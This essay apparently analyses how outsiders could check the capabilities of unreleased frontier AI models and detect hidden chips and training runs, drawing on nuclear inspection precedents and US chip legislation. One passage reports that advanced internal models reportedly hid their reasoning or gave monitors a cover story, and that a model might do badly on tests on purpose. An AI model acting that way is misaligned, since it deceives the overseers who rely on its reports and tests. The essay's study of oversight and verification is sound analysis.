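A machine-checked proof is about the best evidence of a capability that an outsider can get. The proof is written in a formal language, and a program such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. Anyone can rerun the check without seeing the model or trusting its owner. A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but otherwise the program very rarely accepts an invalid proof, so one success is enough to show the capability.

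The check cannot confirm who did the work, so a company might credit its model with ideas that came from its mathematicians. That suspicion is reasonable for a single theorem, but much less so for the OpenAI collection, because it is hard to see how a company could have had people quietly make progress on 372 problems.

A published success proves that a model has an ability, but nothing comparable can show that it lacks one. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries once will miss the ability 90 per cent of the time, and would need 22 independent attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, another post by thezvi, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The more than 3,600 problems without a published result show very little about what the model could not do, because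 further attempts might have worked.

Testers may also have a weaker system than the one the developer uses. Claude Fable 5, which the public could buy, had the same parameters as Mythos 5 but blocked more requests. A test of Fable 5 could therefore miss abilities that Anthropic's staff could use. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model that does this might also do badly on a test on purpose.

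Even the developer may not know where its model's limits are. In April Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not speeding up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. By August its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If an old model and a new one both score near the top of a test, the test cannot show how much better the new one is. A company in that position cannot certify to outsiders that its model is safely below a given level of capability.

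A company's claim that it has no stronger unreleased model also goes out of date quickly. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, the company called it the most capable model it had ever trained, which implied that it had nothing stronger in reserve. Outsiders could not check this, and it would have stopped being true as soon as Model 2 was ready. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, so its description of Model 2 was a month old when it was published.

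### Why chip counts do not settle the question

A low chip count limits what a developer could have trained. The leading developers all have enough chips for a frontier model, however, so outsiders cannot infer from chip counts alone how capable their unreleased models are.

A developer with secret algorithms can have better models than its chip count suggests. At the low end of the estimates that Barnett reports, a developer a year ahead of published methods can do with 100,000 chips what others would need 300,000 to do.

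A model's ability also depends on how much computation its owner uses to run it. The model can reason for longer about a problem, or thousands of copies can attempt it at once. A model that solves a problem one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and one that solves it one time in a hundred needs about 230. Ten times the compute can therefore allow a model to solve much harder problems, if somebody can recognise a correct answer, which proof checkers make easy in mathematics.

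The owner can move chips from serving customers to a research problem without building anything that a satellite could see. Whether it does so depends on what the research is worth. In a study by Field, Douglas and Krueger, described below, one researcher they interviewed guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

Specialised training further weakens the link between compute and capability. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had both GPT-5 and a model that was better at olympiad mathematics, and counting its chips could not have shown that the second model existed. Model 2 is a similar case, with a small lead in general ability and a larger one in AI research. Even someone who knew exactly how much compute went into it would have had to guess which of the two abilities Anthropic was aiming for.

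### The cryptography findings

In late 2026, American companies published some encryption findings from unreleased models and disclosed others only to governments. This allows a comparison of what outsiders could learn in each case.

The published work concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on these standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers concluded the attack was not practical. The cryptographers could reach that conclusion because Anthropic had published its papers and machine-checked proofs.

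The secret findings concerned older encryption that is still widely used. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the government since the summer. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei names no sources.

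On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Eight technology companies told organisations in general to switch as soon as possible.

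Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare, one of the eight, went further. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him as saying that the company had been briefed on "something", that it was a big deal, and that the details would have to wait. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two older methods that protect most internet traffic. British officials then confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but said it posed no immediate threat.

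In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found them.

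An outsider could verify almost none of this directly. The statements support one another, but less than their number suggests, because the American and British governments and Cloudflare may all have learned of the weaknesses from the same few disclosures. The many reports of Iraq's mobile germ factories had the same problem, since nearly all came from one informant, Curveball. American intelligence could not question him, but the NSA has mathematicians who could check a proof, and a company would take a large risk by trying to mislead them. It is not public whether they checked it.

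The companies' behaviour is some further evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had brought forward the replacement of their own older encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive and disruptive, so a company would be less likely to do it if it thought the weaknesses were trivial. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see the work being done, and if quantum computers were not already a reason to do it.

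A company that could break RSA could prove it without revealing its method. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. Cryptographers have published such numbers as challenges, including one with 617 digits. If a company announced the two factors of that number, anyone could check them by multiplying them on a laptop. But the companies said they had not got that far, and no similar demonstration exists for the claim that they could do it with enough compute. A company that had made no progress could not prove that either.

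Without details, people had to guess. Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and there were rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. The official advice to replace old encryption was easier to act on than the rumours, because replacing it makes sense even if the chance that somebody can break it is quite low. People deciding whether to sell Bitcoin that week needed the withheld details much more.

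VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after reviewing them, without saying so publicly. If he is right, the government knows of models whose existence the public cannot confirm, and it can choose which facts about them to release, as the White House did with intelligence on Iraq.

### Unreleased models in China

Much less is public about the models Chinese developers keep in-house than about those American developers keep. Most of what is known about the American models comes from companies that chose to publish and employees who talked to reporters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that laws in California and New York also require developers to report on their internal use of models. Those laws do not apply to a company that operates only in China. The absence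 of reports about strong hidden models in China is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

Some leading Chinese companies, including the developers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, were still publishing their models' weights in late 2026, though the practice was never universal. Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, withheld those of Qwen3-Max when it launched the model in 2025.

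Published weights let outsiders test one model thoroughly, but do not show whether it is the developer's best. Through a technique called distillation, a developer can use the answers of a large unreleased model to train a smaller one for release. The American company Meta did this openly in April 2025, when it published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and said it had used Behemoth, a much larger unreleased model, to help train Maverick. A Chinese company could do the same without mentioning the larger model.

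A company that is short of chips benefits from publishing its model's weights, because other people then pay for the computing needed to run it. The company would benefit less if it took the lead and had something its rivals wanted to copy. So if a company such as Moonshot stopped publishing weights, outsiders would have some reason to wonder whether it had taken the lead. But a wish for more revenue would explain the change equally well, and without the weights outsiders would have lost their best means of finding out.

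The cryptography findings are a reason for caution. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third developer with a similar model could find some too. A Chinese developer or its government would have strong reasons to keep them secret. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work. Tests of Chinese models would not reveal such a theft.

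### Whether more models will stay in-house

Even before Mythos Preview, many AI researchers expected the gap between internal and public models to widen. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models in-house, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on the government. The paper also reports that 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

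The sample is small and not very representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations. They also used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Twelve said that keeping a model internal denies competitors a good research tool, and ten mentioned the shortage of compute, since chips used to serve customers cannot also be used for research. Six mentioned the danger that others could copy or misuse a released model. In favor of release, ten said that companies need revenue and have to impress investors, which is hard to do with a model they don't sell.

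Later events fit some of this reasoning better than the rest. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what others might do with it, which was the least common of the three reasons for secrecy. Its heavy internal use of Model 2 is closer to what most of the researchers had in mind, although the company called this an ordinary experiment, not a way to keep a tool from competitors. Financial pressure did not prevent either decision, but it may help explain why Anthropic was planning a wide release of similar models within two months of announcing Mythos Preview.

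Seven participants thought governments might intervene to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves, and one expected an FBI raid. If VandeHei's account is right, the American government has so far done more to keep strong models from the public than to get them released.

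## How hidden chips and training runs could be made checkable

Outsiders make most estimates of a rival's hardware without the owner's help. They could learn much more if states agreed to checks, or if sellers made checks a condition of buying chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three tasks. Inspectors must find existing chips and monitor them, track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and confirm that monitored chips do only what their owners say.

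They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, because small sites are hard to find and are becoming more useful. But if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only have to do this search once, because no more chips could reach a hidden site. The hidden chips would also become a smaller share of the world's total over time. The million or so H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for were about 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. If 2026 adds nearly 30 million, as recent sales suggest, the same million will be about 2 per cent. That assumes none of the new chips go missing, but nobody is tracking all of them yet.

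### Declarations and the records that test them

A scheme would probably begin with each state declaring its AI chips by serial number and site. Inspectors could check a declaration against the records of the companies that made and sold the chips. Suppose the sellers' records show 500,000 chips going to a country that declares only 430,000. The country might say that the other 70,000 broke. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study in which about 0.45 per cent of the Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre needed replacing each year. At that rate, a stock of 500,000 would lose about 2,250 chips a year, so breakage would explain very little of the gap.

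Checking a state's chip declaration against records works only if somebody other than that state keeps them. Nvidia's sales records would help to test a Chinese declaration, but Huawei's production records are in China, and inspectors would need access to the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think factory monitoring is feasible because few plants can make advanced chips, and such a plant is too large and complex to build in secret today. They expect monitoring to become less feasible if simpler chips become good enough to matter.

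Paperwork is much weaker evidence once chips have been resold several times. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, distributors and a large network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of checking export documents as low, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. They also propose auditing how much compute cloud companies supply to each customer, which could show how much Chinese companies rent abroad. The large American providers would not give ChinaTalk this information.

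### Inspecting declared and suspect sites

Inspectors who visit a declared site can compare the serial numbers on its chips with the records. Such visits already happen under American export controls. Deceiving inspectors is harder than falsifying documents, but it is still possible. American prosecutors allege that the people behind the Supermicro smuggling scheme filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors were there. Inspectors can guard against dummy servers by switching on a random sample of chips and having each prove its identity with the secret cryptographic key it contains.

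Inspections also take a lot of staff, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the American controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that the bureau pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Inspectors would not have to travel to the chips, and an owner whose chips had gone to another country would struggle to get them back in time.

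Asking for the return of a few randomly chosen chips would probably expose a large diversion, but not the loss of a few racks. Bloomberg reported that the cloud company Megaspeed had imported 136,000 chips and that about 50,000 were missing. Nvidia later said it had found the missing chips in warehouses. If those 50,000 had left the region, five random requests would have had about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 1 per cent of the chips had gone, a 90 per cent chance would have required about 230 requests.

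Fixed cameras can monitor a site between inspections. The IAEA seals its cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands. AI now makes it easier to fake the footage. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to fool both systems at once.

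None of this covers sites that their owners have not declared. Several draft agreements address these with challenge inspections, which let one party demand access at short notice to a place it suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members this right since 1997, but none of them used it in the first 25 years. A demand is a public accusation, and a government that turns out to be wrong embarrasses itself and may reveal what its spies believed.

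### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

A chip can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. The signature shows which chip answered, and the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

The time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply proves very little, because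 a nearby chip may have a bad connection.

Ordinary networks are slow and irregular, so a verifier has to allow extra time, which a smuggler can exploit. Suppose the limit for a landmark in Singapore has to be 30 milliseconds because honest data centres in Malaysia sometimes take that long. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal over a direct fibre could make the round trip in about 26 milliseconds and pass the test. Each extra millisecond allowed lets the smuggler put chips another 100 kilometres away.

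In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) try to remove this slack by putting a radio in the same package as the chip and timing its replies over a low-delay form of 5G. In their simulations, the system rejected every reply that a smuggler relayed over 300 kilometres of fibre, whereas ordinary 5G rejected them all only when the fibre was 2,000 kilometres long. About one legitimate reply in a thousand also fails, so the verifier would not flag a chip until it had missed nine of its last thousand checks. The researchers have not built the system, and they simulated a cell with a single device and no other traffic. The system would also need new chips, so it could not help find those already sold.

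A version without the radio is much closer to use. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype already exists for the H100. They cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is very little compared with the price of the chips. They recommend dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely, because a closer landmark can set a tighter limit on where a chip could be.

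A verifier cannot use timing to locate a chip that is switched off, so the method could not have settled whether Megaspeed's missing chips were in warehouses, as Nvidia said, or in China. It also fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer from the approved place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the method's main security problem, and think chips probably need better protection before the method would work against a determined state.

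### Chip location law in the United States

Nvidia already offers some of this technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several sites, and it has confirmed that it is developing location checks based on signal delay, starting with its Blackwell chips. The software is optional, though, and as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, whoever operates the chips can remove it. Smugglers would not install it, but it may still help honest buyers show where their chips are. If most of them did so, a refusal would become more suspicious.

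Congress has been considering whether to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require American AI chips sold abroad to have a way to verify that nobody has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031.

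The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could track the chips. Nvidia did not comment. Foster is hardly neutral, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work both support him on feasibility, though they do not show that the checks would withstand a serious attempt to cheat.

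*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's sponsor offered in June, would add a version of that bill to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to bring in the requirement and let it choose the method: audits at the buyer's site, regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls the chips, location checks based on signal delay, or anything else that gives enough confidence. The department could also keep a register of exported chips with their locations and users. The text does not direct the department to require a remote off switch or a physical change to the chip, so it would not bring about a design like that of Rajaraman and colleagues, which needs both.

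Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who can predict the date can move chips into place beforehand, much as Iraqi officials moved material out before UNSCOM's early visits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The department could meet it by choosing audit dates at random.

In November the Act was one of three chip bills under discussion for the defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed several chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last that three export-control bills needed to join the package, and that the final text was still to come.

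Even if it passes, the Act will leave most of the problem of hidden chips unsolved. It would apply to American chips when they are exported or transferred abroad, so it would not cover chips already smuggled into China or Huawei's own chips. It also exempts chips inside the United States. It could make future smuggling harder, but a treaty between rivals would need rules that cover both sides.

### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

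Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing. Most proposals for checking this go back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a model from Google DeepMind. Shavit wanted states to be able to prove they had followed rules on large training runs without handing over their models or data.

In Shavit's scheme, software on each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The chip can store a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single number in the snapshot changes. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the code, the settings and full copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors later collect a random sample of chips and read the fingerprints, and the developer must produce a transcript that accounts for each one.

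The inspectors then test the transcript. They take one saved copy of the model, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer used other data or invented the transcript, the two should not match. The inspectors need to repeat only a sample of the run. If they divide it into 5,000 stretches and repeat 50, they use 1 per cent of the original compute. If the developer falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, the inspectors have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. If it falsified only ten of the 5,000, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

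In practice the match is never perfect, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to keep discrepancies small enough to be accepted. Later in 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed a further test based on a model's tendency to memorize recent training data unusually well. If a saved copy shows no sign of recent training on the data in the transcript, something is wrong. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool such re-runs as an open research problem.

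Somebody also has to repeat the work on computers that both sides trust, because whoever runs the test could steal the model or fake the result. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A joint site could be small, since it would repeat only samples of the work, but each side would have to make sure the other had not tampered with the hardware.

An accurate transcript of one training run does not rule out a second run on the same chips. Inspectors would therefore add up the chip-hours that the declared work needed and compare them with the chip-hours available. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of them, the remaining 720,000 are enough for about 10²⁴ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. Training GPT-5 on the unaccounted hours would take more than five years, so this accounting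 is good enough for a rule about the largest models but useless for one that forbade runs of 10²⁴ operations.

A developer could also hide spare chip time by understating how efficiently a declared job ran. If it reported 30 per cent utilisation when the job actually achieved 40, a quarter of the chips' time would be free for secret work, while every hour would appear to be in use. To detect this, inspectors need their own estimate of how efficiently the job could have run, which requires knowing a good deal about how the developer works.

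### Measuring beside the chips

Instruments attached to the machines can test these claims without relying on the chips' own records. A power meter shows when chips are busy, so it would reveal that a rack declared idle was in use. It cannot by itself distinguish declared work from secret work.

A network tap gives more detail by copying the data that passes between chips, so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared job. Baker and colleagues favour taps and sensors partly because inspectors could add them to existing chips and both sides could vet the devices. The strongest taps would still need redesigned equipment around the chip, and nobody has finished the software for checking whether the traffic matches the declared job.

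Limiting the network between chips may be simpler than monitoring its traffic. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a full set of updates at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, whereas a finished model answering a customer sends out a few bytes per word. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables, but not see the code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and Rahman's simulated runs used ordinary internet connections, so the limit would have to fall as these methods improved.

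Scher and Thiergart also describe a more ambitious device, a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, takes its own snapshots and controls which other chips it can talk to. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The estimate assumed a determined effort, with money and staff that most of this work still lacks.

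### People who know about a violation

People who work at a site can report what happens there even if no monitoring devices have been installed. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the most ready to use of their methods, because neither needs new technology. A treaty could require each state to give AI workers a confidential way to contact inspectors, along with legal protection and perhaps money or resettlement abroad.

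The chance that someone reports a secret site depends on how many people know it is secret. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. Both figures could be far lower in practice, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them, and fear of punishment would silence them all at once. A promise of protection is also hard to believe in a police state. Blix reported in January 2003 that the Iraqi scientists his inspectors had asked to interview would speak only if an Iraqi official was present or the interview was at a government office.

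### Why the layers have to fail separately

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. National intelligence includes spies and "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites and intercepts. Each layer is meant to be able to expose a violation by itself, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six.

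Suppose three layers each catch half of all violations. If they fail independently, all three miss a violation 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so together they catch 87.5 per cent. But a single trick may defeat all three. In the second row of the table, such a trick works 40 per cent of the time, although each layer alone still catches half of violations. The last column uses Bayes' rule to update the estimate of an official who initially puts the probability of a violation at 0.30, assuming no false alarms.

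| How the layers fail | Violations that at least one layer catches | Suspicion after all three find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 87.5% | 0.05 |
| One trick defeats all three 40% of the time | 60% | 0.15 |
| Always together | 50% | 0.18 |

In the worst case, the second and third layers add nothing except cost. This could happen if the layers rely on a shared list of chips. If inspectors install taps and meters only on registered chips, an unregistered chip avoids both, and if it is an old model without the right security features, it avoids the first layer as well. A shared supplier is also a danger, since a state that makes both the chips and the meters could falsify both. The human layers are useful mainly because they fail for other reasons. For example, an engineer could still talk even if a chip's serial number had been forged.

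More verification layers also produce more false alarms. If each of three layers independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a violation, an honest state has about a 14 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm. The parties need to agree beforehand how to follow up an alarm, or honest states will soon regret joining.

### What nuclear inspectors have caught and missed

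The IAEA has the longest record with this kind of work. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, compare the results with the operator's books, put seals on containers and leave cameras running. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. No state is known to have built a nuclear weapon from material it secretly took from a declared site under IAEA inspection.

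Accounting for nuclear material by measurement is imperfect. At a plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also need cameras and seals. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them one by one.

The agency has done much worse at undeclared sites. It missed Iraq's weapons programme before 1991. An Iranian exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Libya bought centrifuge parts in secret until 2003, and Syria was building a reactor that the agency did not know about when Israel bombed it in 2007. All four states had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of their declared material.

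After the failure in Iraq, the agency began to judge each state's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one site at a time. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that sign it must declare more, including their uranium mines and manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 2003 swabs from a workshop in Tehran picked up particles of enriched uranium, even though Iran had refurbished the workshop.

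A data centre leaves no such dust, so inspectors who found an empty hall with heavy cabling and cooling could guess that it had held AI chips, but not what the chips had computed. The wider rights also last only as long as the state allows them, as Iran showed when it stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

South Africa is the best example of inspectors establishing what a state did in the past. They had been checking the uranium it declared since it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. When it disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear bombs, they had to work out how much bomb-grade uranium it had ever made and whether all of it was still there.

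The inspectors compared the uranium that South Africa declared with a total from the enrichment plant's daily records, which went back to the 1970s. The two figures never match exactly for a plant of that kind, but the difference was within the uncertainty of the records. The inspectors also interviewed staff from the weapons programme, examined the remaining equipment and watched workers fill in the shafts that South Africa had drilled for a nuclear test. They concluded that the declaration was consistent with the evidence, but did not claim to have proved that no uranium was missing.

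The plant's records let inspectors check South Africa's claims about its past, as Shavit's transcripts and chip logs are meant to do for the claims of AI developers. The plant's records existed only because the operators had kept them for years before anyone thought of showing them to an inspector. A developer that may someday want to prove that it never trained a forbidden model would have to start keeping such records now. South Africa wanted the world to believe it, so its case shows how well verification can work with a willing state but is little evidence of how it would work with an unwilling one.

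### What could work within a few years

Researchers disagree about how soon these methods could support an agreement between rivals. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly checked data centre to analyse the results. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years, because the devices move around and armies will not let rivals examine them.

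Harack and colleagues base these judgements on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that spies and soldiers use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. A scheme that works under those conditions should also work under easier ones. But the five years begin only when serious effort does, so each year that governments wait delays the date by a year.

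The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thinks states could begin sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper threshold and 18 days to reach the lower one.

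Under the plan proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. If they could not verify what some of the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power, so the plan would not have to wait for better technology. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. GPT-5 used about 66 times as much compute as the plan's ban would allow.

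Much of the disagreement over timing is therefore about what states would give up. Harack and colleagues want a scheme that lets secret and commercial computing continue, which requires hardware that nobody has built. MIRI's plan would work with today's tools if states allowed inspectors on site and accepted that chips would sit idle.

The low limit is hard to check because satellites cannot find a group of 16 chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips have been smuggled into China to form about 41,000 groups of that size. MIRI's draft relies on intelligence agencies, police, sales records, electricity data and informants to find them. Other drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban only training runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The higher limit would be far easier to check, but it would allow much more capable models.

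Many of the methods that don't need a rival's consent are already in use, but many of the methods that reveal what chips are doing need the rival to cooperate.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | In use for American exports | None for foreign suppliers; the rival's for its own factories |
| Site inspections | In use for some American exports | The owner's and the host state's |
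| Random return of chips | Proposed | The buyer's, as a condition of sale |
| Location by signal delay | Prototype, with an Nvidia version in development | The operator's, unless the seller builds it in |
| Repeating samples of training | Research | The developer's and its government's |
| Network taps and power sensors | Parts exist, but not a complete system | The owner's and its government's |
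| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready to set up | None for people who flee; the rival's for those who stay |
| Satellites, intercepts and spies | In use | None |

A seller can impose some checks as a condition of sale, but only while the buyer needs its chips and trusts them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. If Chinese companies buy from Huawei instead because of such checks, Nvidia's records and location software will cover a smaller share of China's compute. Baker and colleagues hope to avoid depending on one side's chips by using devices that both governments have vetted, but the two would have to start working together before either had much reason to trust the other.

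## How unreleased models could be made checkable

Counting chips and repeating parts of a training run can show how much computing went into a model, but someone still has to test what the model can do. Companies and outside testers have mostly timed their safety tests for a model's public release. In January 2025, METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this is too late, because staff can misuse a model, or a thief can steal it, before its release.

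Outsiders could learn more about unreleased models in four ways. Companies could disclose more about them, or evaluators could work inside the companies. The law could require companies either to wait or to release a model before using it to build the next one. Rival states could also test each other's models in a data centre that both trust.

### What companies have to disclose

According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require frontier developers to plan how they will manage the risks of using models internally, and to report on their safeguards and the risks that remain. Companies sign the European code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to send a state office a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use every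 three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Companies would publish some of it and report some privately to regulators. Maheshwari and colleagues want a company to write a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house, so that a regulator would at least know the model exists.

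The Californian law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. A company can also mislead readers without writing anything false. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

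The public knows about this difference only because an outsider read both versions. The company's February report had a similar gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that the public version left out.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company started using them. Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

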